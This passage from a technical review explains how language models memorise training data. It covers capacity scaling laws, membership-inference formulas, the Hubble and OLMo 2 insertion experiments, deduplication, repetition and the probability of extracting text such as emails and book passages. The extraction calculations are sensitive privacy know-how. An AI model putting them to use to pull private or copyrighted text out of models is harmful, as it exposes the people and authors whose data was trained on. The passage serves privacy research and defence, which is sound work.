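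Song and Ye offer a simpler description, in which the time needed depends on how full the model is. Let f be the amount of information in the data divided by the model's estimated capacity. For values of f between about 0.02 and 0.51, they found:

passes needed to memorise the data ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 f)

If the data would fill 40% of a model's capacity, the formula gives about 1,000 passes. In a model twice as large, the same data would fill 20% and need only about 110. If the data and the model both double, the fraction filled stays the same and so does the number of passes. The formula is an exponential curve fitted to results from tiny two-layer models, and its form has not been derived. It can't reliably predict the number of passes for data that far exceed a model's capacity, which is the usual situation in pretraining.

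### What happens when the data exceed the capacity?

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from web pages, cut into 64-token sequences with duplicates removed. They measured the size of each dataset by the number of bits a reference model would need to store it. When a dataset was small compared with the model's capacity, the model could memorise most of it and predicted new text poorly.

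The test loss rose as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded that capacity. This pattern is called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to rely on what the texts have in common, which also helps it predict new ones.

Unintended memorisation per sequence rose with the number of parameters and fell as the dataset grew. Total memorisation, when measured against a stronger reference model, also began to fall once the data exceeded the trained model's capacity. Part of that fall comes from the choice of reference. A small model may predict a text better because it was trained on it, but still worse than the reference model does. The text then counts as zero bits of memorisation, even though there is a perplexity gap.

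The sequences a model still memorised at that stage were unusual. In a model with 20 million parameters, 17 of the 20 most memorised sequences contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in the data. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings on unconventional text, described earlier.

A model can start to generalise before it fills its capacity. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Some models had room to memorise every training answer but learned the general rule without memorising them first. This happened when learning the rule took fewer passes through the data than memorising an equal amount of random data would have. In larger models, memorisation was faster than learning the rule, and the models memorised first. Capacity limits how much a model can memorise,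 but what it learns first also depends on how hard the pattern is to find.

### A scaling law for membership inference

The same study produced a formula for how well the plain loss separates members from non-members. It predicts the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are members with the share of members that the test flags. When half the texts are members, perfect detection gives 1 and flagging texts by coin toss gives 0.5. (Flagging everything gives 0.67, so F1 is a poor guide to how weak tests compare.) The formula is:

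F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))]

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and r is the amount of data relative to the model's capacity. The 2025 preprint prints this ratio inverted, as capacity divided by data, but the published constants make sense only if r increases with the amount of data. With the printed ratio, the formula would predict almost perfect detection for an infinitely large dataset, whereas the paper states that detection should then fall to chance.

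In the formula, r appears to be the uncompressed size of the data in bits divided by the number of parameters, without the factor of 3.6. The dataset sizes that Morris and colleagues calculated from the formula fit if r is about 15.6 times the number of training tokens per parameter, and encoding a token chosen at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes 15.6 bits.

Morris and colleagues fitted the formula on small models and then tested it on two larger ones, which used the same designs as the smallest and largest GPT-2 models. For each, they chose dataset sizes that the formula predicted would give F1 scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95.

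| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.10 billion | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 125 million | 0.39 billion | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 125 million | 0.87 billion | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.2 billion | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion | 4.9 billion | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.9 billion | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

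The predictions were close except in the middle, where a small change in the amount of data makes a large difference to the score.

The formula separates the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training data. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 10.9 billion training tokens, it predicts an F1 of 0.55. Making the model ten times larger with the same data would raise the prediction to 0.96, while training the original model on ten times the data would lower it to 0.50. If both the model and the data were ten times larger, the prediction would still be 0.55.

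Carlini and colleagues warned in 2022 that memorisation would probably get worse as models grew. Their experiment kept the data fixed, and the formula also predicts an increase in that case. Developers have since increased the amount of data too. OLMo 2 1B, for example, trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter before mid-training, and at that ratio the formula predicts an F1 of 0.50. An average text is therefore less likely to be easier to detect from its loss in a newer, larger model, though this conclusion doesn't extend to texts with many copies. The Hubble experiment in the next section tests the effect of corpus size more directly, by inserting the same texts into a smaller and a larger training set.

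The formula applies only to tests based on the plain loss, so a model may have memorised some of its training data even if the prediction is 0.50. Hayes and colleagues used stronger tests with many reference models, and the success of these tests varied unevenly with model size, as a later section explains.

### Two rough estimates

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or an average of about 0.002 bits per training token. That is about 0.0013 nats, enough to reduce perplexity by 0.13%. For a 1,000-token document, the model would have about 2 bits, enough to record which of four equally likely words occurred at one point in the text.

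This estimate is generous because it assumes that the model uses all its capacity for individual texts and none for grammar, facts or other general knowledge. With a capacity of 1 bit per parameter, the average would be about 0.0005 bits per token.

A model also doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly among its training tokens. If each token would otherwise have a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits), 28.8 billion bits could store about 10 billion tokens completely, or one in 1,500.

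Conversely, the gap in the OLMo 2 experiment can be used to estimate the amount stored. One copy lowered the loss by 0.0221 nats per token, or 0.032 bits. If every one of the 50 billion tokens in mid-training had the same effect, the total would be about 1.6 billion bits. This would fit within the estimated capacity of a model with one billion parameters, which is 3.6 billion bits. It would also just fit if the capacity were 2 bits per parameter, but not if it were 1 bit per parameter.

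The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiment. The documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted made up only 0.135% of the tokens, and the effect on the rest of the mixture may differ.

The gap can also be larger than the amount of information stored. The token-counting model from the second section had a gap of 0.275 nats. Its loss on a training token was 0.490, which is only 0.203 below the best possible loss on new tokens, 0.693. The other 0.072 arises because the model does worse than necessary on new tokens. Adding up gaps would therefore overstate the model's storage by about a third. The size of this error for a large language model is unknown.

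Even so, the estimate suggests that the mid-training effect can't apply to all the text the model read earlier. Over the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0.032 bits per token would total 128 billion bits, about 35 times the estimated capacity. Unless the gap greatly overstates how much the model stores, the average gap for pretraining text must be much smaller by the end of training. The decay that Banaei and colleagues observed during mid-training makes this plausible.

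## How do repetition and longer training affect the gap?

A text with many copies in the training data can have a large perplexity gap even when the average text has almost none. Extra copies come from duplicates within the data and from training on the same data more than once. How much each copy adds to the gap depends on how much other text the model trains on, and in some cases on when the copies appear during training.

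### The Hubble experiment

In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained matched pairs of models to measure memorisation at different levels of repetition. One model in each pair trained on filtered web text, and the other trained on the same text with extra documents inserted. The models in the four main pairs had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

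The inserted documents imitate text developers worry about, including book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each document 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so the counts would be accurate. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

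The researchers placed each copy between two ordinary documents, so it could begin at almost any point in a chunk of training text, unlike in the OLMo 2 experiment.

The table shows the AUC for separating members from non-members by plain loss, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members are documents that the researchers assigned zero copies. The control is the 8-billion-parameter model trained on none of the inserted documents.

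| Copies | Book passages, control | Book passages, 8B | Book passages, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Biographies, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.538 | 0.506 |
| 4 | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.504 | 0.652 | 0.557 |
| 16 | 0.495 | 0.732 | 0.552 | 0.897 | 0.696 |
| 64 | 0.540 | 0.996 | 0.730 | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| 256 | 0.545 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The control column shows how far the AUC strays from 0.5 by chance. The single-copy passages happened to be slightly easier than the non-members, which gives the control an AUC of 0.522. The 8B model's AUC with one copy is 0.539, so most of its apparent success does not come from training on those passages. With 16 copies the effect is clear in the 8B model, and with 64 the separation is almost perfect. The 1B model needed about four times as many copies to reach a similar AUC.

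The biographies in the table describe invented people and follow a fixed template. Their losses probably vary less than those of book passages, so a gap of the same size stands out more.

Min-K%++ beat the plain loss on book passages with 16 copies (AUC 0.813), but reached an AUC of only 0.949 with 256 copies. A possible reason is that, past a certain point, its formula gives lower scores as the model memorises the text better. If the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over several wrong tokens, a correct token with probability p scores √((1 − p)/p), which is 0.5 when p is 0.8 but only 0.1 when p is 0.99.

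A gap in loss also appears before a model can recite a text. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage significantly lowered the model's loss on that passage, but the rate of exact reproduction didn't change noticeably until there were 16 copies.

### Dilution in a larger corpus

The Hubble models allow a direct test of corpus size, because the same texts were inserted into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For nearly all the types of text that Wei and colleagues tested, the 8B model memorised less from a given number of copies when it trained on the larger corpus. They conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with more data.

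The direction of the effect is clear, but results from two corpus sizes aren't enough to establish that only relative frequency matters. If that were true, five copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as one in the smaller. The larger corpus also meant more training between copies, more training after the last copy and a longer learning-rate schedule. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

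Dilution is also a weak defence for text with many copies. Each book passage is 1,000 characters long, or roughly 250 tokens, so 64 copies make up about 16,000 tokens, or one in every 31 million tokens of the larger corpus. The 8B model's loss still separated passages with 64 copies from unseen ones almost perfectly.

### Does it help to place sensitive text early?

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens, each receiving the documents during only one half or one quarter of training. When the documents were inserted in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation on their tests. When they were inserted in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one that received the same documents throughout. Across checkpoints, memorisation rose during the insertions and decayed afterwards, even for texts with 256 copies. The researchers therefore advise developers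 to place sensitive text early in training.

In the OLMo 2 experiment, by contrast, documents inserted early had about the same effect by the end as those inserted late. The learning rate most likely explains the disagreement. In OLMo 2's mid-training, early documents had a larger initial effect but were also forgotten more, and these two differences almost cancelled out. They might not cancel out in a longer run at a higher learning rate.

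A rough calculation with the OLMo 2 figures shows how the balance can tip. Early documents there had a peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token, of which 21% survived, and late ones had 0.0217, of which 82% survived. Suppose that doubling the learning rate throughout doubles the first effect and squares the share that survives, and that tripling it triples the effect and cubes the share:

| Learning rate | Final effect, early documents | Final effect, late documents |
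|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Doubled | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| Tripled | 0.002 | 0.036 |

The early documents lose their advantage because the initial effect grows in proportion to the learning rate, while the share that survives shrinks exponentially. This exponential decay exaggerates the loss, since Banaei and colleagues found that forgetting slowed over time. But the comparison is relevant to full training runs like Hubble's, because the learning rate in OLMo 2's main pretraining reached more than five times the rate at which its mid-training began.

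The final learning rate also matters. Hubble's learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, so the last insertions still changed the model appreciably, and little training remained to undo the change. OLMo 2's fell to zero, so its last insertions barely changed the model.

The clearest case of forgetting comes from training at a constant learning rate. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, without repeating text or decaying the learning rate. They compared its loss on earlier batches with its average loss on unseen text. The gap was largest for text seen about 150 million tokens earlier and had mostly disappeared for text seen 1 to 5 billion tokens earlier. The curve looked the same for checkpoints taken after 20 billion and 500 billion tokens.

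The experiments also measured different things. Banaei and colleagues compared each document's loss under two nearly identical models, which can reveal a difference of 0.02 nats per token. Many of the Hubble tests check whether a model picks or generates the right answer, so text described as "forgotten" in the Hubble results could still have a small gap.

Early placement is therefore sensible in a long pretraining run with a high learning rate, as long as the text doesn't appear again later. It would have made little difference in OLMo 2's mid-training. It also doesn't protect text in intermediate checkpoints, which some developers publish.

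Removing memorised text after training is harder. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on the larger Hubble model, aiming to erase half of the texts with 256 copies and keep the other half. All three also damaged the texts they were supposed to keep.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Most repetition in pretraining data is accidental, and two papers from 2022 argued for removing it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee and colleagues deleted repeated passages of at least 50 tokens and near-identical documents, and their models then produced memorised text about a tenth as often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated sequences that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as sequences that appeared once.

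That ratio is compatible with a drop in loss that grows only in proportion to the number of copies. In the OLMo 2 experiment, each copy lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats per token. At that rate, nine more copies would lower it by 0.18 nats per token, or 7.2 nats over a 40-token passage, making the whole passage e^7.2, or about 1,300, times as probable.

Standard deduplication misses copies with small changes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether such near-duplicates still help a model memorise the original. They generated 100 artificial passages of about 100 tokens and made nine altered versions of each, replacing a fixed number of tokens with plausible alternatives. They then hid each original and its nine variants in a book and fine-tuned CroissantLLM once on all 100 books. A membership test based on a reference model gave these results for the original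 passages:

| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original only | 0.59 |
| Original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the versions with four replacements gave about 85% as much extra separation as nine exact copies. Even versions with a third of their tokens replaced gave about 23%. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory because the model combines overlapping fragments from different texts.

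Four evenly spaced token replacements are enough to get a sequence past a filter that looks for 50 identical tokens in a row. Such near-duplicates also occur naturally. Among sequences with exact duplicates in the Pile, almost 30% also had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed. For 10% of them, there were as many near-duplicates as exact ones.

A count of exact copies can therefore understate how often a model has seen a passage, which affects earlier studies that related memorisation to such counts. The experiment used a small fine-tuning set and artificial passages with unusually high perplexity, so the exact percentages may not carry over to pretraining.

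Near-duplicates also caused a problem in Hubble. One of its test sets contained groups of questions about the same sentence, and the random assignment gave different numbers of copies to questions in the same group. Models trained with the insertions answered more than half of the zero-copy questions correctly, while the control models answered almost none. Wei and colleagues concluded that this test set couldn't be used to study dilution.

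Facts can still be recovered from a model trained on more thoroughly reworded text. Wei and colleagues trained another 8B model on paraphrases of the invented biographies instead of exact copies. Given the rest of a biography, it picked the correct missing detail from a list up to 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. Given only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the exact-copy model at high repetition counts. But training on paraphrased test questions didn't help either a 1B or an 8B model answer the originals.

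### Repeated passes over a whole corpus

Before 2024, developers trained most large language models with a single pass over the data. They now often repeat high-quality data because there isn't enough of it. For example, OLMo 3's training allows four to seven passes over some types of text, according to Zuo and colleagues. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes were almost as useful as the same amount of fresh data. Further passes helped less and less, and after about 16 they added almost nothing.

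These findings concern loss on unseen text, so they don't mean that four passes are harmless for memorisation. In four passes, a model trains on every text at least four times, and in the OLMo 2 experiment four copies of a text had about three and a half times the effect of one.

The perplexity gap can widen because the loss on seen text falls, because the loss on unseen text rises, or both. These invented losses illustrate the difference:

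| Passes | Loss on seen text | Loss on unseen text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1.50 | 3.60 | 2.10 |

Between the first and fourth passes, loss falls twice as much on seen text as on unseen text, so the gap grows by 0.25 nats. Between the fourth and sixteenth passes, the gap grows by another 1.80 nats, as loss falls by 1.40 on seen text and rises by 0.40 on unseen text. "Overfitting" usually refers to this rise in unseen loss. Stopping training when unseen loss is lowest avoids the rise but still leaves a gap of 0.30 nats.

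Both parts count towards average counterfactual memorisation, which is practically equal to the average gap. An outsider who compares the model with a good reference model would mostly detect the fall on seen text.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 passes over 75 million tokens of web text. The loss on unseen text reached its lowest value, 4.015, after 16 passes and rose from then on.

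Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, used a model about twice as large and a tenth as much data. On Korean web text, loss on unseen text was lowest, at 4.91 nats, after about 4.4 passes through the data. By the end of training, after about 22 passes, it had risen by about 2.5 nats, which increased perplexity from about 136 to roughly 1,600. Decaying the learning rate reduced the rise by only 11% on Korean text and 7% on Japanese text.

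The earlier turning point fits the effects of model size and data described in the previous section. Chen and colleagues trained on 0.5 tokens per parameter, while Shin and Kim trained on about 0.02. But the languages and training settings also differed, so the ratio may not be the only cause.

The number of useful passes may also depend on the amount of other training between them. Zuo and colleagues repeated 800 million tokens of maths text, mixed with different amounts of web text. Accuracy on maths problems peaked after about 30 passes when each pass included 50 million tokens of web text, and after about 175 when each included 800 million. They suggest that a text becomes useful again once the model has forgotten it.

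Spacing can't explain all of this. Adding 50 million tokens of web text to the maths text increased the distance between repetitions by only 6% but improved accuracy dramatically, so variety in the data must have helped too. The model had only 100 million parameters, and a larger one might take longer to forget.

### Does adding noise reduce memorisation?

Replacing some of the input tokens with random ones can get more out of repeated data. The model still has to predict the original next token, but its input changes on each pass. Chen and colleagues found that replacing 15% of tokens this way lowered the best loss on unseen text from 4.015 to 3.841 and delayed it from pass 16 to pass 28. Replacing 15% of tokens with a special marker helped less, giving a loss of 3.910.

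Combining a lower rate of random replacement with two other changes gave the lowest loss, 3.805. The model read some sequences backwards, and it sometimes had to predict a token further ahead instead of the next one.

Noise has a cost, because a model that can't fully trust its input makes more cautious predictions. Shin and Kim derive this for a simple artificial source in which each token depends only on the one before it. The best prediction is then:

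prediction = α × true probabilities after this token + (1 − α) × average probabilities in the corpus

Here α is the probability that the input token is genuine, about 0.85 on this source. Noise raises the loss most on predictable text. If the next token is certain, but rare in the corpus as a whole, its predicted probability falls from 1 to about 0.85, which raises the loss by 0.16 nats. If the previous token gives no information about the next one, both sets of probabilities are the same and the loss does not change.

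Replacing tokens raises the loss from the start of training and helps only once the loss on unseen text would otherwise begin to rise. When Shin and Kim trained on web text for only two passes, replacing tokens increased the lowest loss by 0.06 nats. Over about 22 passes, it removed 35% of the later rise on Korean text and 38% on Japanese. Only one of the ten real datasets they tried, highly repetitive text converted from a table of census records, ended with a higher average loss.

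Reducing overfitting didn't reduce memorisation, though. On the artificial source, noise reduced the rise in loss on unseen text by about 60% at two of the three levels of predictability that Shin and Kim analysed in detail. The loss on the training data stayed about the same or fell, and the models reproduced a larger share of 50-token training passages word for word. The gap narrowed because the models did better on unseen text. The penalty that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used in fine-tuning, described earlier, acts on memorisation more directly.

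### Repeating a small part of the data

Repetition can raise the loss on unseen text even when most of the training data is fresh. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In each run with repetition, 90% of the training tokens came from documents used once, and the other 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. The researchers kept that share fixed and varied the size of the pool, so halving the pool doubled the number of times it was repeated.

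Loss on unseen data was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. With few repeats, the pool of repeated data is large and almost as useful as fresh data. With very many repeats, the pool is so small that the model can memorise it without much effect on anything else. In between, the pool is small enough to memorise but large enough to distort what the model learns. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to language models.

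| Parameters | Most harmful number of repeats | Size of the repeated pool |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens |
| 344 million | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens |

The number of repeats that did the most harm fell almost in proportion as model size grew, so larger models were most vulnerable when a larger pool of data was repeated fewer times. If this trend continued, ordinary levels of duplication could harm very large models, but the researchers warn against using the formula for exact predictions at that scale.

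At its worst, repetition raised the unseen loss by between 1.0% and 4.2%. Even these small increases matter, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. The largest model had the same loss that a model trained without repetition would reach with only 67% of the computation. Leaving out the repeated tokens would have reduced computation by only about 10%, so in this case training on them was worse than leaving them out. The 67% is a rough estimate because it relies on a curve fitted to six models.

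Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the Hubble models, where repeated insertions made up at most 0.08% of the tokens. A few heavily repeated documents can therefore have a large perplexity gap without visibly affecting the model's overall performance.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset, and there is less later training to erase the effect of each example. The gap can therefore grow much larger than in pretraining.

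Early work looked at which parts of a model are responsible for memorisation. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on reports of drug side effects using LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices. Larger matrices led to more memorisation, but with diminishing returns. In the attention layers, matrices that changed the information passed on from earlier tokens contributed more to memorisation than those that changed which tokens the model attended to.

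Savine also found that the model completed training texts more accurately when their perplexity after fine-tuning was low. This correlation doesn't show how much the model had memorised, since predictable text is easy to complete anyway.

Developers normally stop fine-tuning when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise, but this may be too early for models that reason step by step. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on worked solutions written by other models. They fixed the number of training steps at 51,200, with one example per step, and varied the number of distinct examples. They tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

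| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo 3 7B: training tokens predicted correctly | Olmo 3 7B: test questions answered correctly | Qwen3 4B: test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 12.4% |

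Olmo 3's accuracy more than doubled with more passes over its training examples, then levelled off once the model had memorised them. Over the same range, the model's training loss fell almost to zero while its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially, which is severe overfitting by the usual standard. The smaller Qwen model also improved at first, but lost most of the gain with further repetition.

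The two measures can disagree because held-out loss depends on predicting the exact wording of someone else's solution, and a correct solution can be written in many ways. After many passes over the training data, the model assigns very high probability to its own way of writing a solution, so the loss is high wherever the held-out solution differs.

Part of the improvement also came from the model finishing more of its answers, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. After one pass, it finished only 24% of them before reaching the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Training on solutions with incorrect final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that the model was learning how to use abilities it already had. Kopiczko and colleagues say they don't have a full explanation for the improvement.

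If these results hold more widely, developers will have a reason to keep training until the model has memorised its fine-tuning data, which matters when that data is private. The percentages for training tokens measure how often the model's most probable token is correct, given the correct text so far. At 98%, the model would choose a different token in about 20 places in a 1,000-token solution. At 100%, a user could recover the whole solution word for word by giving the model the original question and always taking its most probable token.

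## When can a model be made to reproduce its training text?

A model can reproduce a passage only if it gives a high probability to every token in it. Most texts with a perplexity gap don't meet this condition, because training lowers the loss on them far too little.

### From loss to generation probability

Suppose a model has an average loss of L nats per token on a continuation of T tokens, given the prompt. The generation probability follows directly from the definition of loss:

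generation probability = e^(−T × L)

For a continuation of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of each token | Generation probability | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 10% | 10^−50 | 3 × 10^50 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 2 × 10^−22 | 2 × 10^22 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 10^−11 | 2 × 10^11 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.005% | 66,000 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 8% | 35 |

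In the OLMo 2 experiment, one copy of a document lowered the loss by an average of 0.0221 nats per token. Over a 50-token passage, this multiplies the probability of generating the text by e^1.1, or about 3. If the loss was initially 2.3 nats per token, the probability rises from 1 × 10^−50 to 3 × 10^−50, so the model is still extremely unlikely to reproduce the passage. For the model to generate it about once in 66,000 attempts, training would have to lower the loss by 2.1 nats per token, about 95 times the effect of that single copy.

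The same small gap matters more for text that is already easy to predict. At a loss of 0.25, an attacker needs about 800,000 attempts. Lowering the loss by 0.0221 reduces this to about 270,000.

Reproduction depends on the model's loss on these 50 tokens after this prompt. A scientific paper with an average loss of 2.3 may end with a standard licence notice that the model reproduces easily. But one improbable token can stop the model from reproducing a passage whose other tokens it predicts well. If 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the last has a probability of 0.001, the probability of generating all 50 is only 0.06%.

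The sampling method also affects how likely a model is to reproduce a passage. A common method, top-k sampling, considers only the k most probable tokens at each step and scales up their probabilities so that they add to 1. If k is 40 and the top 40 tokens hold 90% of the probability at every step, a 50-token passage becomes about 194 times as likely if all its tokens are in the top 40, and impossible if any are not.

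### From ranking outputs to counting attempts

Early studies of extraction relied on ranking texts by perplexity. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that a canary's rank in *The Secret Sharer* is the number of guesses an attacker would need when trying the candidates in order of increasing perplexity. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues also used perplexity to help choose which of GPT-2's outputs to check. Ranking can uncover memorised text that nobody knew to look for, but it doesn't measure how much of the training data a model would reproduce.

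Most later studies start from known training text. They use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and check for an exact match. Carlini, Lee and colleagues did this with the GPT-Neo models. A match must usually be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that a shorter match may just be a common phrase.

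Greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no answer, which can be misleading. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, a model with 12 billion parameters predicted the first 36 tokens of a training passage correctly but ranked the correct 37th token second, so the greedy output went wrong there. Given the correct 37th token, the model ranked every later token in the passage as the most likely. With top-k sampling, it would produce the whole continuation in 16.2% of attempts.

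Hayes and colleagues therefore measure how many attempts extraction takes. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)^n. To succeed at least once with probability s, an attacker needs:

n ≥ ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − q)

For the passage above, this gives 17 attempts for a 95% chance of success. At a generation probability of 0.1%, it gives about 3,000.

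Researchers who already have the passage can calculate the probability that the model will generate it, instead of repeatedly prompting the model to see how often it does. Hayes and colleagues checked this method by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the success rates matched the calculation.

They then tested models from the Pythia family on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in the training data:

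| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Extracted with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The last column stays well below 100% because top-k sampling can't produce a continuation that contains a token outside the top 40.

Greedy decoding understates what an attacker could extract with many attempts, but it can overstate what an ordinary user would see. For the smaller model, sampling needs about 17 attempts per email to match the greedy rate, if an email counts as extracted only when the chance of success is at least 50%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more under repeated sampling at every number of attempts.

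With enough attempts, a model might also produce a text it had never seen. To check, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that was not in the training data. For 0.3% of these emails, the model had at least a 90% chance of generating the text within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. This suggests that the test does detect memorisation, but spam and office correspondence may differ in how predictable they are. The researchers also didn't use the comparison to set a probability threshold for memorisation.

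The same measure works for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in varying orders. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averages the generation probability over several runs, because the probability depends on the order in which the model fills in the tokens. Filling in fewer tokens at a time made exact reproduction more likely. When both kinds of model continued a given prompt, the diffusion models leaked much less personal information than ordinary language models.

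### Setting a threshold with unseen text

A generation probability is evidence of memorisation only if it is higher than expected for comparable text outside the training data (non-members). Cooper and colleagues test this formally. They collect non-members that match the texts under test in source, format and length, score both groups the same way, and use the non-members' scores to set the threshold.

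With 5,000 matched non-members and an acceptable false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest generation probability among the non-members. A text counts as memorised only if its probability is higher. Another non-member from the same source would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five, and therefore passing the threshold, would be 5/5,001, just under 0.1%.

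This reasoning holds however the probabilities are distributed. But the guarantee is an average over possible sets of non-members, so the false-positive rate for a particular set can differ from the target. With 5,000 non-members and a target of 0.1%, the actual rate falls between 0.03% and 0.21% in 95% of cases. A text that falls below the threshold may still be memorised, since another prompt might make the model reproduce it.

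Comparing training passages with unseen ones can show that a test doesn't measure memorisation. Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages that they included in the prompt. It copied 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones exactly. Without the unseen passages, the first figure might have looked like massive extraction.

For a more realistic test, they gave the base version of the same model 50 tokens from Wikipedia entries and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50. The 5,000 members came from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and the 5,000 non-members came from entries dated 2024.

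| Length of continuation | Members completed exactly | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the same test flags non-members. For 10-token continuations, it is 24% of the rate for members, so a study that looked only at members would overstate memorisation. The test doesn't identify which completions matched by chance. For 50-token continuations, the floor comes from a single supposed non-member, whose text the researchers found in the training data.

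Short continuations produce more matches but weaker evidence. Cooper and colleagues showed this by using generation probabilities instead of greedy decoding, and fixing the false-positive rate at about 0.1% for both 10-token and 50-token continuations. A 10-token continuation then needed a probability above 95% to count as memorised, because the model could predict some unseen ones almost as confidently. A 50-token continuation needed only about 1 in 112,000. These thresholds correspond to losses of 0.005 and 0.23 nats per token. After subtracting false positives, they found memorisation in 1.06% of members at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50.

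These results depend on how well the two groups match. WikiMIA also splits Wikipedia by date, and Das and colleagues showed that its two groups can be separated with a simple word count. If entries from 2024 are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training, the false-positive floors are too low. This is a bigger concern for the 10-token result, where the two rates are closer.

### How much of a book can a model reproduce?

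Average rates are a poor guide to any particular work, which is what matters in a copyright dispute. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports tests of 14 models on 200 books. The researchers picked half of the books at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The other half, which they chose deliberately, included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

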